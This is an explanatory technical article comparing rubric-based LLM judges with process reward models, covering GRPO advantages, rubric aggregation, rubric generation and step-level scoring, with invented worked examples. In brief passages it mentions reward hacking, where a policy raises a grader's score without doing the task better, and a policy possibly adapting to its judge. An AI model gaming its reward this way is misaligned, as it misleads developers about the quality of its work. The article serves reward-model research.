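# Rubric-based LLM judges and process reward models: grading final outputs compared with grading reasoning steps

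## What is being compared?

Anyone who trains or tests a language model needs a way to grade what it writes. A program can check an arithmetic problem by comparing the final answer with the known result, but a medical explanation or a legal memo has no such result, and even in mathematics a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Developers therefore often use a second model as the grader. One common kind, the *LLM judge* (LLM stands for large language model), reads another model's output and scores it, often against a *rubric*, a written set of criteria that may be weighted. Another, the *process reward model* (PRM), scores each step of the reasoning.

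The PRM is based on a distinction that Uesato and colleagues drew in 2022 between two kinds of feedback. *Outcome supervision* is feedback on the final result alone, and *process supervision* is feedback on each intermediate step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied this distinction to harder mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) traces a shift in reasoning research from outcome supervision towards process supervision. An LLM judge fits neither term neatly because its rubric may cover the answer, the working or both, even though it usually gives a single score.

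### From a score to a training signal

The model that writes the answers is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It usually writes out its reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before its final answer. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the answer. A *reward model* is a trained model that takes a problem and a rollout and returns a score.

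The simplest use of such a score leaves the policy unchanged. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes N answers to the same problem and a program keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Lightman and colleagues tested their graders this way. They held the policy fixed and counted the problems for which the top-scoring solution had the right answer.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes rollouts, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more likely and low-scoring text less likely. When answers are easy to check, the grader can be a short program instead of a model. In this setup, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the program extracts the final answer and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not. For computer code, the program runs tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*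 (2025) gives the example of adding up the primes below 20, where the reward is 1 if the extracted answer is 77, regardless of how the policy reached it.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rule-based checks of this sort, plus an equally weighted reward for keeping to the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team avoided both outcome-based and process-based neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises the grader's score without doing the task better. Trained graders should therefore be compared with rule-based checks, which take little compute and are harder to exploit. However, rule-based checks need a known answer or a test to run, and they return one number for a rollout that may be thousands of tokens long.

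How that one number reaches the tokens depends on the algorithm. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional model to estimate at every token how much reward is still to come. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that model and so saves memory. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

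A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and A_i is the *advantage*, which sets how much the algorithm strengthens or weakens what the policy wrote. If a policy makes ten attempts and five are right, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is right, it gets +3 and the other nine get about −0.33. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal.

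Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, in large groups, the division weights an improvement in a problem's success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves in 1 or 99 of a hundred attempts. Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops the division and so removes the extra weight on very easy and very hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that problems that only a few rollouts solve then count for less, even though the policy may have the most to learn from them.

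With or without the division, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces or discourages the good steps and the mistakes in a rollout together. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it is much of the reason for grading steps.

### Three choices in one

The comparison between LLM judges and process reward models combines three choices that a developer can make separately. The first is whether the grader scores the whole output or each step. The second is whether to prompt a general-purpose model with written criteria or train a model on labelled examples. The third is whether the criteria stay the same for every task or change with the context. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), makes a similar separation. It sorts graders by what they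 score and, independently, by whether they return only a number or write out an assessment first, as a *generative reward model* does.

Real systems exist for every combination of the first two choices. Lightman and colleagues trained both an *outcome reward model*, or ORM, and a PRM. They trained the ORM, which gives one score to a whole solution, on solutions that a program had marked right or wrong by the final answer. They trained the PRM on about 800,000 labels that people had attached to single steps. Rubrics as Rewards instead prompts a judge to check the whole output against a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the criteria in that rubric as a weighted mix of mandatory, important, bonus and penalty items. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompted judge to grade steps.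 The judge decides whether a solution satisfies each rubric item and names the numbered step to which the item applies.

| | Prompted with written criteria | Trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores the whole output** | Rubrics as Rewards: verdicts on all criteria merge into one reward | ORM of Lightman and colleagues: predicts whether the solution is correct |
| **Scores each step** | Step-wise rubric judge of Xie and colleagues: each verdict belongs to one step | PRM of Lightman and colleagues: predicts whether each step is correct |

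The third choice, whether criteria are fixed, is independent of the other two. The judge prompt of MT-Bench, a test of chat models, lists the same qualities for every question, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Xie and colleagues use a different rubric for each mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues describe Co-ReAct, a system that writes new criteria before each action of an AI agent, based on what the agent has done so far. A typical PRM scores without written criteria, and its standard is implicit in the labels it learned from.

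The categories in the grid overlap. Chen and colleagues define a rubric as a set of explicit, structured criteria that a grader can verify one by one, yet they classify the work of Lightman and colleagues as a "holistic" rubric for steps, which they regard as a forerunner of true rubrics. Training can also produce a PRM that works much like a judge. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a small PRM that writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions, it scored 85.2 out of 100, ahead of prompted judges such as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus but behind OpenAI's o1-mini. The PRM and the judges all graded steps, so the result helps compare ways of making a grader but doesn't show whether steps are the right thing to grade.

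### What "context-aware" means

Applied to a PRM, "context-aware" has a narrow meaning. The score of a step depends on the problem and on all the steps before it. In a simplified form of the notation of Liu and colleagues:

r_i = R(problem, steps 1 to i − 1, step i)

A process reward model (PRM) needs to see the earlier steps because a line such as "so x = 7" is right or wrong only relative to the equations above it. But using context to score a step is different from using criteria that change with the context. A PRM can apply the same standard, "is this step correct?", to every step. A judge with a rubric written for one specific problem may still grade only the final output.

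Grading a step in context can also be difficult. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the meaning of "correct" can become ambiguous after the first error, because a later step may follow flawlessly from a false one. It therefore defines its training target as the position of the first wrong step, and Lightman and colleagues likewise supervised their PRM only up to that point. Some researchers instead use "PRM" for a model that estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. That estimate can differ from the correctness of a step, since a valid step may lead to a dead end.

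### An illustrative example

The following problem and its scores are invented for illustration. Three boxes hold 12 eggs each, and four eggs break. How many whole eggs are left?

- **Solution A:** 3 × 12 = 38 eggs. 38 − 4 = 32 eggs. Answer: 32 eggs.
- **Solution B:** 3 × 12 = 36 eggs. 36 − 4 = 31 eggs. Answer: 31 eggs.

The right answer is 32. Solution A reaches it through two errors that cancel, since 3 × 12 is 36 and 38 − 4 is 34. Each is a *trace error*, a mistake in the reasoning of a solution whose final answer is correct. Solution B starts correctly but makes a mistake at the end.

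A rubric for the problem might give 5 points for the right answer, 2 for showing the working, 2 for getting all the arithmetic in it right, and 1 for stating what is counted (eggs). No item earns partial credit. For the step scores, 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect.

| Grader | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 1 | 0 |
| Rubric, judge detects the bad arithmetic | 8/10 | 3/10 |
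| Rubric, judge misses the bad arithmetic | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Step scores (step 1, step 2) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Even the careful judge scores A five points above B. The judge is applying the rubric correctly, since the rubric gives half the marks to the answer. A gets no credit under step scoring. Its second step scores 0 because 38 − 4 is not 32. If the policy had written 38 − 4 = 34, that step would have been the ambiguous case, where the arithmetic is correct but the premise is false.

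To choose between A and B in best-of-N selection, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, and the choice can depend on how it combines them. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Under this rule, A and B tie at 0. Averaging, another common rule, gives A 0 and B 0.5, so the program would keep B, which has the wrong answer.

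We can see how these grades affect training by adding a third rollout, C, whose steps, 36 and 32, are both correct and get full marks from every grader. With the answer check, GRPO gives A and C an advantage of +0.71 each and B −1.41. It therefore reinforces the false line "3 × 12 = 38" as much as C's correct working, and penalizes B's correct first line as much as the rest of B. The careful judge's scores of 8, 3 and 10 change the advantages to +0.34 for A, −1.36 for B and +1.02 for C. A's advantage is now a third of C's, but GRPO still reinforces its false arithmetic. The careless judge's scores of 10, 5 and 10 give the same advantages as the answer check.

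*DeepSeekMath* also sets out a version of GRPO for step scores. It normalises the scores of all the steps in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the rollout. In the example, the tokens of A's two steps get −2 and −1, those of B's get 0 and −1, and those of C's get +2 and +1. The policy now learns to avoid A's reasoning despite its right answer. But B's correct first step gets no credit, because the −1 for the error after it cancels its own +1. Whether steps that are scored separately also get separate credit depends on how the algorithm uses the scores.

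Cases like A and B are common in practice. Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions to training problems from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and judged every step. Among solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of the solutions contained at least one wrong step. Among solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. A single reward for each whole solution would have reinforced those wrong steps and penalised those correct ones. The exact percentages may be somewhat off, because 18 solutions had a wrong answer but no wrong steps, which suggests some noise in the step judgements or the answer check.

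## How does a language model grade an answer against a rubric?

An LLM judge produces a grade the same way it produces any other text. A program puts the question, the answer and the grading instructions into a prompt, the judge writes a reply, and the program extracts a verdict or a number from it. Most of the design work goes into the prompt and the arithmetic applied to the extracted results.

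### What goes into the prompt

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three grading formats that developers still use. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *single-answer grading*, it scores one answer. In *reference-guided grading*, the prompt also contains a reference answer.

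Pairwise comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. For a group of 16 rollouts, comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while scoring each answer alone takes 16. However, single-answer scores depend more on the choice of judge. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had three judges grade the same answers from 20 models to 610 mental-health conversations. The judges ranked the models almost identically, but on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 0.077 above the overall average and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 0.045 below it. Such gaps make scores from different judges hard to compare. They matter less in GRPO training, because subtracting the group's mean removes any leniency that applies equally to every rollout.

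A reference answer helps when a wrong answer might mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt and in 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading. The count fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the answers and then received its own solution as a reference. These results are for a 2023 model, but current rubric methods use the same idea when they build criteria from a reference answer.

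Including graded examples in the prompt can also make a judge more accurate. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for rubric grading. On college chemistry exam answers, its judge gave the right verdict on 78.0% of criteria with instructions alone and 80.7% with five graded examples added.

### One mark or many verdicts

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and its judge gives each answer a single mark out of 10. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that this mark combines separate qualities such as accuracy, relevance and creativity.

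G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, introduced in the same year, can score one quality at a time, such as the coherence of a summary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure. The judge first writes out a list of evaluation steps for that quality. A program then reads off the probability P(s) that the judge assigns to each mark s from 1 to 5 and takes the weighted average:

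score = Σ s · P(s)

In an example from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a judge marking from 0 to 100 puts 60% probability on a mark of 30 and 40% on a mark of 40, so the score is the weighted average, 34. Judges tend to give many answers the same whole number. Averaging separates some of these ties, which makes the score more useful for GRPO.

Scoring on a scale works better if the prompt describes each level. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, the judge scores conversational quality from 1 to 5, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A conversation too short to assess gets a 4, because a 5 requires the assistant to have demonstrated that quality.

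Much recent work on rubrics instead has the judge answer yes or no for each criterion. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Flathers and colleagues reproduce its grading prompt, which gives the judge the conversation and one criterion and asks for an explanation followed by true or false. An answer must satisfy every part of a criterion to meet it, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. For these, the judge must report whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good. If the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information" and the answer is accurate, the judge should return false.

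HealthBench makes a separate call to the judge for every criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend this because when a judge assesses several qualities together, its judgment of one tends to affect its judgment of the others. Their toolkit also lets the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. Grading each criterion separately requires many calls. With 16 rollouts and eight criteria, a single training prompt needs 128 calls.

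*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) says that checklists are easy to add up but coarse, written critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, and scales with described levels fall in between. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, and it matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no criterion for factual accuracy. On four criteria with graded levels, it matched only 38–58% of the time, though it was within one level in 85–93% of cases. Because the test had only one yes/no criterion, the gap may have more to do with what that criterion measured than with its format.

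### From verdicts to a reward

The usual way to turn the verdicts into a reward is a weighted average:

reward = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k

Here c_k is 1 if the judge finds that the answer satisfies criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between short and long rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this scoring method *explicit aggregation* in *Rubrics as Rewards* and point out that an automatic answer check is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

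HealthBench uses a variant in which each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), and the denominator includes only the positive points. A harmful answer can therefore score below zero on a conversation, although the final average over all conversations cannot be negative.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested *implicit aggregation*, in which the judge sees the whole rubric at once and gives the answer one overall mark from 1 to 10. A program then rescales the mark to between 0 and 1. This method takes one call per answer and has no weights to tune. The judge can also give a low mark for a fatal error, whatever else the answer gets right. However, the mark doesn't show how much each criterion contributed to it.

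One of their published rubrics shows how a summed score can lose information. It grades answers to the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones (the reason for a partial dose, the calculation steps and the patient's values), one optional item (what the patient's base deficit indicates) and one pitfall (ignoring the risk of overcorrection). In the experiments with explicit aggregation, these four categories had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so the weights of the seven items total 5.3.

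Suppose one answer satisfies everything except the safe dose, and another gives the safe dose but leaves out the patient's values and the remark about the base deficit. Each loses 1.0 and scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. GRPO would reinforce both answers equally, even though one gets the dose wrong. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential item as one whose absence makes the answer invalid, but the weighted sum does not enforce that.

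### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, start from the same weakness, that different patterns of verdicts can have the same total. They add that a criterion's points express how much it should count, not how well it separates the rollouts being compared. In their training groups, 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout. Under a weighted sum, those criteria add the same amount to every reward, so they don't affect which rollouts GRPO favours.

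Their method, *Rubric Response Theory* (RRT), treats a rubric like an exam. It borrows item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. An answer of quality z passes the criterion with probability

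P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z = b. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on the answer, given a prior assumption that qualities follow a normal distribution around zero.

For example, a rubric might have two criteria that both have a discrimination of 1 but have difficulties of 0 and 2. If each criterion is worth one point, an answer that passes only the easier one ties with an answer that passes only the harder one. With a prior variance of 1, RRT estimates their qualities at about 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. A small network predicts each criterion's discrimination and difficulty from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works on rubrics it has not seen. RRT updates these predictions from new verdicts as the policy changes.

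RRT can use the same model to choose which criteria to judge. After the first few verdicts, RRT estimates the quality of each rollout and calculates how much each remaining criterion would reveal about rollouts of that quality. A criterion that every rollout will almost certainly pass reveals little. The judge then assesses the most informative criterion, RRT updates its estimates, and the process repeats until it reaches a set budget.

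Yazdani and colleagues trained three policies on four datasets. With Qwen3.5-4B, the policy satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria under RRT than under GRPO with summed points. With the other two policies, the methods performed equally well. Each condition had only one training run, so the 1.7 points could partly be chance. The evidence that RRT can use fewer judge requests is stronger. With half the criteria, it scored 73.9 on the points-weighted measure, compared with 73.8 for summed points and the full rubric, and it made 49% fewer judge requests on the two datasets where the team measured this. But RRT still scored 73.2 with a random half of the criteria, so careful selection accounts for only part of that result.

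RRT also assumes that every criterion in a rubric reflects one underlying quality, which isn't true of a rubric that rewards both brevity and completeness. And it ignores the points the rubric's author assigned, so the reward is unaffected if a doctor gives ten points to "advises calling an ambulance" and only one to "uses a friendly tone". This did no visible harm on average in the experiments, where the points-weighted score with Qwen3.5-4B also rose by 1.7, but it would worry a developer who set the points for safety reasons.

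### Who writes the criteria?

For HealthBench, physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. Few developers can pay for that much expert time, especially for training sets with tens of thousands of prompts. The cheaper approach is to give a language model the question and a good reference answer and ask it to write the rubric.

The prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used for this ask for 7 to 20 items, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. The four categories are:

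- **Essential:** critical facts or safety checks.
- **Important:** key reasoning, completeness or clarity.
- **Optional:** helpful style or extra depth.
- **Pitfall:** common mistakes or omissions.

Each item has to be self-contained, so that a reader without medical training could check it. For a question about stones in the ureter, for example, the item names the type of CT scan that detects them best. An item such as "names the right scan" would require the judge to know which scan that is. Much of the expertise therefore comes from the reference answer, and the judge mainly checks whether the answer being graded contains a stated fact.

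Pitfalls are harder to write. Gunjal and colleagues say they word theirs positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that satisfying one earns credit. But in their template, pitfalls begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric follows this format. A judge that reads such an item literally would mark it as satisfied when the answer makes the mistake, and a positive weight would then reward the mistake. HealthBench avoids this problem by using negative points and giving the judge explicit instructions.

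### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets, RaR-Medicine and RaR-Science, with about 20,000 prompts each and an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them.

The comparison included several other reward signals. In one, the judge gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10 without any rubric. In another, it gave this mark after comparing the answer with the reference. A third used the same four criteria for every prompt: whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful.

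Implicit aggregation with prompt-specific rubrics did best overall. It improved scores over the plain overall mark by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard multiple-choice science questions. The generic criteria did worse because they didn't cover what each question required. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the HealthBench test, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from the model adapting to that judge. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond, since its questions have known answers.

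A second experiment helps separate the effects of the rubric and the reference answer. The team trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Overall mark, no reference | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, compared with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
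| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Most of the improvement over grading with neither therefore came from the reference alone. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference did about as well as the reference alone, so they are useful where no reference exists.

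Small gaps in these results mean little. Rubrics that o3-mini wrote from a reference scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another, in what appears to be the same set-up, so the model-written and physician-written rubrics are roughly equal. In the other comparison, training on essential items alone gave 34.9%, removing the category labels gave 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Having more criteria seems to have helped, but there is no evidence that the weights did. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes matter. The ambiguous wording may also have contributed.

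Rubrics made the most difference when the judge was weakest. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

### Repairing weak rubrics

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a difficult question. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. When it used rubrics it had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, which is worse than guessing.

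They attribute this to four defects. Rubrics leave out important qualities, combine several qualities in one item, favour the worse answer, or count the same quality more than once. Their method, *Recursive Rubric Decomposition* (RRD), tries to correct these in a loop:

1. A model writes a first rubric after reading the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
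2. If more than two of the sample answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, since a criterion that most answers satisfy does little to separate them.
3. A filter removes any criterion that prefers answers from a weak model (Llama 3 8B) to answers from a strong one (GPT-4o). Another removes criteria that overlap with existing ones.
4. The loop stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

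On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Whether this helps depends on how independent the new criteria are. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that a rubric prefers the wrong answer. In the simplest case, with m equally weighted criteria, it is

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

Here μ is how strongly each criterion leans towards the better answer, σ is the size of its random error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two criteria. If ρ is 0, every new criterion lowers the bound. If ρ is 0.2, 20 criteria lower it only as much as about four independent ones would, and no number of criteria can lower it more than five independent ones would. RRD therefore measures how the verdicts on different criteria vary together and gives less weight to criteria that overlap, without needing human labels.

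GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 73.3% with the full method. Rubrics from a single pass over the sample answers gave 66.8%, splitting and filtering raised this to 70.0% with equal weights, and correlation-based weights added the other 3.3 points. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57.4% with no rubric, 56.0% with single-pass rubrics, and 64.8% with the full method. The loop therefore helped Llama, the weaker judge, more than it helped GPT-4o.

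Its accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the sample answers. It was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Gemini is the stronger model, so its answers may have served as informal reference answers, and some of the improvement may come from its knowledge. The filter in step 3 has a related weakness because it assumes that the stronger model's answers are better. Shen and colleagues note that this assumption can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and they recommend turning the filter off there.

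They also used RRD rubrics to train two small policies on 4,000 real user prompts, with an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. The reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. This comparison is weak evidence because each method's reward came from its own rubrics. The gains were smaller on separate tests. On BiGGen Bench, which covers a range of open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training and 82.8% after training with RRD, compared with 79.2% after training with single-pass rubrics and 78.5% after training with a judge that used no rubric.

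### Tasks without a checkable answer or steps

Many of those user prompts have no correct answer that a program could check and no sequence of steps that a PRM could score. The same is true of a reply to a worried patient or a piece of creative writing. A language model can still grade the responses against a rubric, because a criterion can cover any property of the finished text, including its tone, completeness or fit with the user's request.

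Rubrics are particularly useful for catching omissions. Suppose a reply to someone with chest pain contains only true and sensible sentences but never advises them to call an ambulance. A model that checks each sentence for correctness would find nothing to mark as wrong, but a rubric can make that advice a criterion and deduct points if it is missing.

Grading against a rubric can be cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complicated instructions, using Gemini 3 Flash to judge its answers against expert-written rubrics with an average of 7.4 criteria. Judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps. Each step covered 32 prompts with eight answers each, so the judge graded 12,800 answers at roughly a tenth of a cent per answer. Time can be a bigger constraint than money. In experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, judging was the slowest measured stage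 of every training step.

The $12 run raised the average rubric score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint, which Rao and Callison-Burch had selected using those same prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of answers, the gain was 0.023 and was not statistically significant.

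## How does a process reward model score a step, and where do its labels come from?

A rubric judge can start grading once someone has written the criteria, but a typical process reward model (PRM) first has to learn from *step labels*, which are marks that people or programs attach to individual steps in example solutions. The meaning of a PRM's scores depends largely on where those labels come from.

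### One score per step

Before scoring, a program splits the solution into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to start each step on a new line so that the program could split the text at line breaks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, split solutions at blank lines instead in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

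The PRM is a language model that reads the problem and the solution and produces a prediction at the last token of each step. Because it processes text from left to right, each prediction depends only on the text up to that point. One pass over the solution therefore scores every step, which takes much less compute than having a judge write a verdict on each one.

PRMs produce a step's score in several ways. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict a one-token label after each step and used the probability of a good label as the score. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) did much the same with two special tokens, one for a step that could lead to the right answer and one for a step that could not. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a single number.

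Training pushes each score towards its label. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, summed over the steps:

L = −Σ [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

Here r_t is the PRM's score for step t and y_t is the label, 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. If the PRM scores a step 0.9 and the label is 1, the step adds 0.11 to the loss. If the label is 0, the same score adds 2.30, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The label can also be a fraction, such as 0.25, in which case the loss is lowest when the PRM outputs 0.25.

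### Correctness, value and progress

Nothing in this loss determines what the score measures, because the labels can record different properties of a step:

- **Correctness:** whether the step is valid, given the problem and the steps before it.
- **Value:** how likely the policy is to reach the right answer from this point.
- **Progress:** how much the step changed that likelihood, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding this change in *Rewarding Progress* (2024).

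Value and progress depend on which policy finishes the solution, but the correctness of the steps already written does not. A strong policy may complete a half-finished proof nine times in ten, while a weak policy almost never does.

The egg problem from the first section shows how much the measures can differ. Three boxes hold 12 eggs each, four eggs break, and 32 are left. Suppose the policy solves the problem in 7 of 8 attempts from scratch, in 2 of 8 after the false line "3 × 12 = 38", and in every attempt after the correct line "3 × 12 = 36".

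| Step | Correctness | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A, "3 × 12 = 38" | 0 | 0.25 | −0.625 |
| Solution A, "38 − 4 = 32" | 0 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Solution B, "3 × 12 = 36" | 1 | 1 | +0.125 |
| Solution B, "36 − 4 = 31" | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The false line "38 − 4 = 32" makes the most progress because it cancels the earlier error and reaches the right answer. A policy trained on progress would learn to write it. However, a correctness score gives full marks to a line that only repeats the question, such as "there are three boxes". The progress of that line is 0, so a progress reward would not encourage a policy to pad its solutions with true but useless statements.

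### From step scores to a solution score

For best-of-N selection, a program has to turn the step scores into one number for the solution. It can multiply them, take the lowest or take the last. The choice can change the winner, as in this invented case:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ten steps at 0.95 each | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Q | 0.98, 0.70, 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

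The minimum favours P, which has no doubtful step. The product favours Q because P loses a little at each of its ten steps. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions, but this made little difference in their tests. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem, their PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum.

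The product makes sense only if each score is the probability that a step is correct. If the scores are values, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem half the time and writes a four-step solution with no errors, scored 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The product is only 0.125. The last score already reflects the whole solution, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using it for PRMs trained on value-like labels. In their experiments, it clearly beat the product and the minimum for these PRMs but did worse than both for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

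This pattern has exceptions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* presents a PRM that predicts correctness, but using the last step's score worked marginally better for it than multiplying the step scores. It seems safest to test the rule for combining scores along with the PRM.

A program can also combine the scores with a vote. It groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and returns the answer with the highest total. Three solutions that reach 32 with scores of 0.4 each would beat a single solution that reaches 31 with a score of 0.9.

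### Writing out a check before scoring

A PRM that scores in a single pass gives no reason for its number. It also has no room to redo a calculation before grading it. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, trained a PRM that first writes an analysis of the step. The analysis reviews the earlier steps, asks what the current step is trying to do and where its data come from, checks that it fits with what came before, and verifies the calculation. The PRM then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct. It repeats this several times, ten by default, and the score is the average probability of "yes":

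r_t = (1/K) Σ P("yes" | problem, steps 1 to t, analysis k)

She and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, write four analyses of each human-labelled step. They first trained the PRM only on the analyses whose verdict matched the human label, about 289,000 of them. In a second stage, they also used the analyses with wrong verdicts, and trained the PRM to prefer analyses that ended in the right verdict.

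On ProcessBench, where a grader has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none, R-PRM averaged 65.2 out of 100 after the first stage of training and 70.4 after the second. Zhang and colleagues had trained a PRM from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same human-labelled dataset, but without written analyses, and it averaged 56.5. Written analyses may not account for the whole gap, because R-PRM also benefited from training on analyses produced by Llama. But R-PRM did more than reproduce Llama's grading, since Llama scored only 58.0 when it graded the steps itself. Filtering the analyses against human labels probably explains part of R-PRM's lead over Llama.

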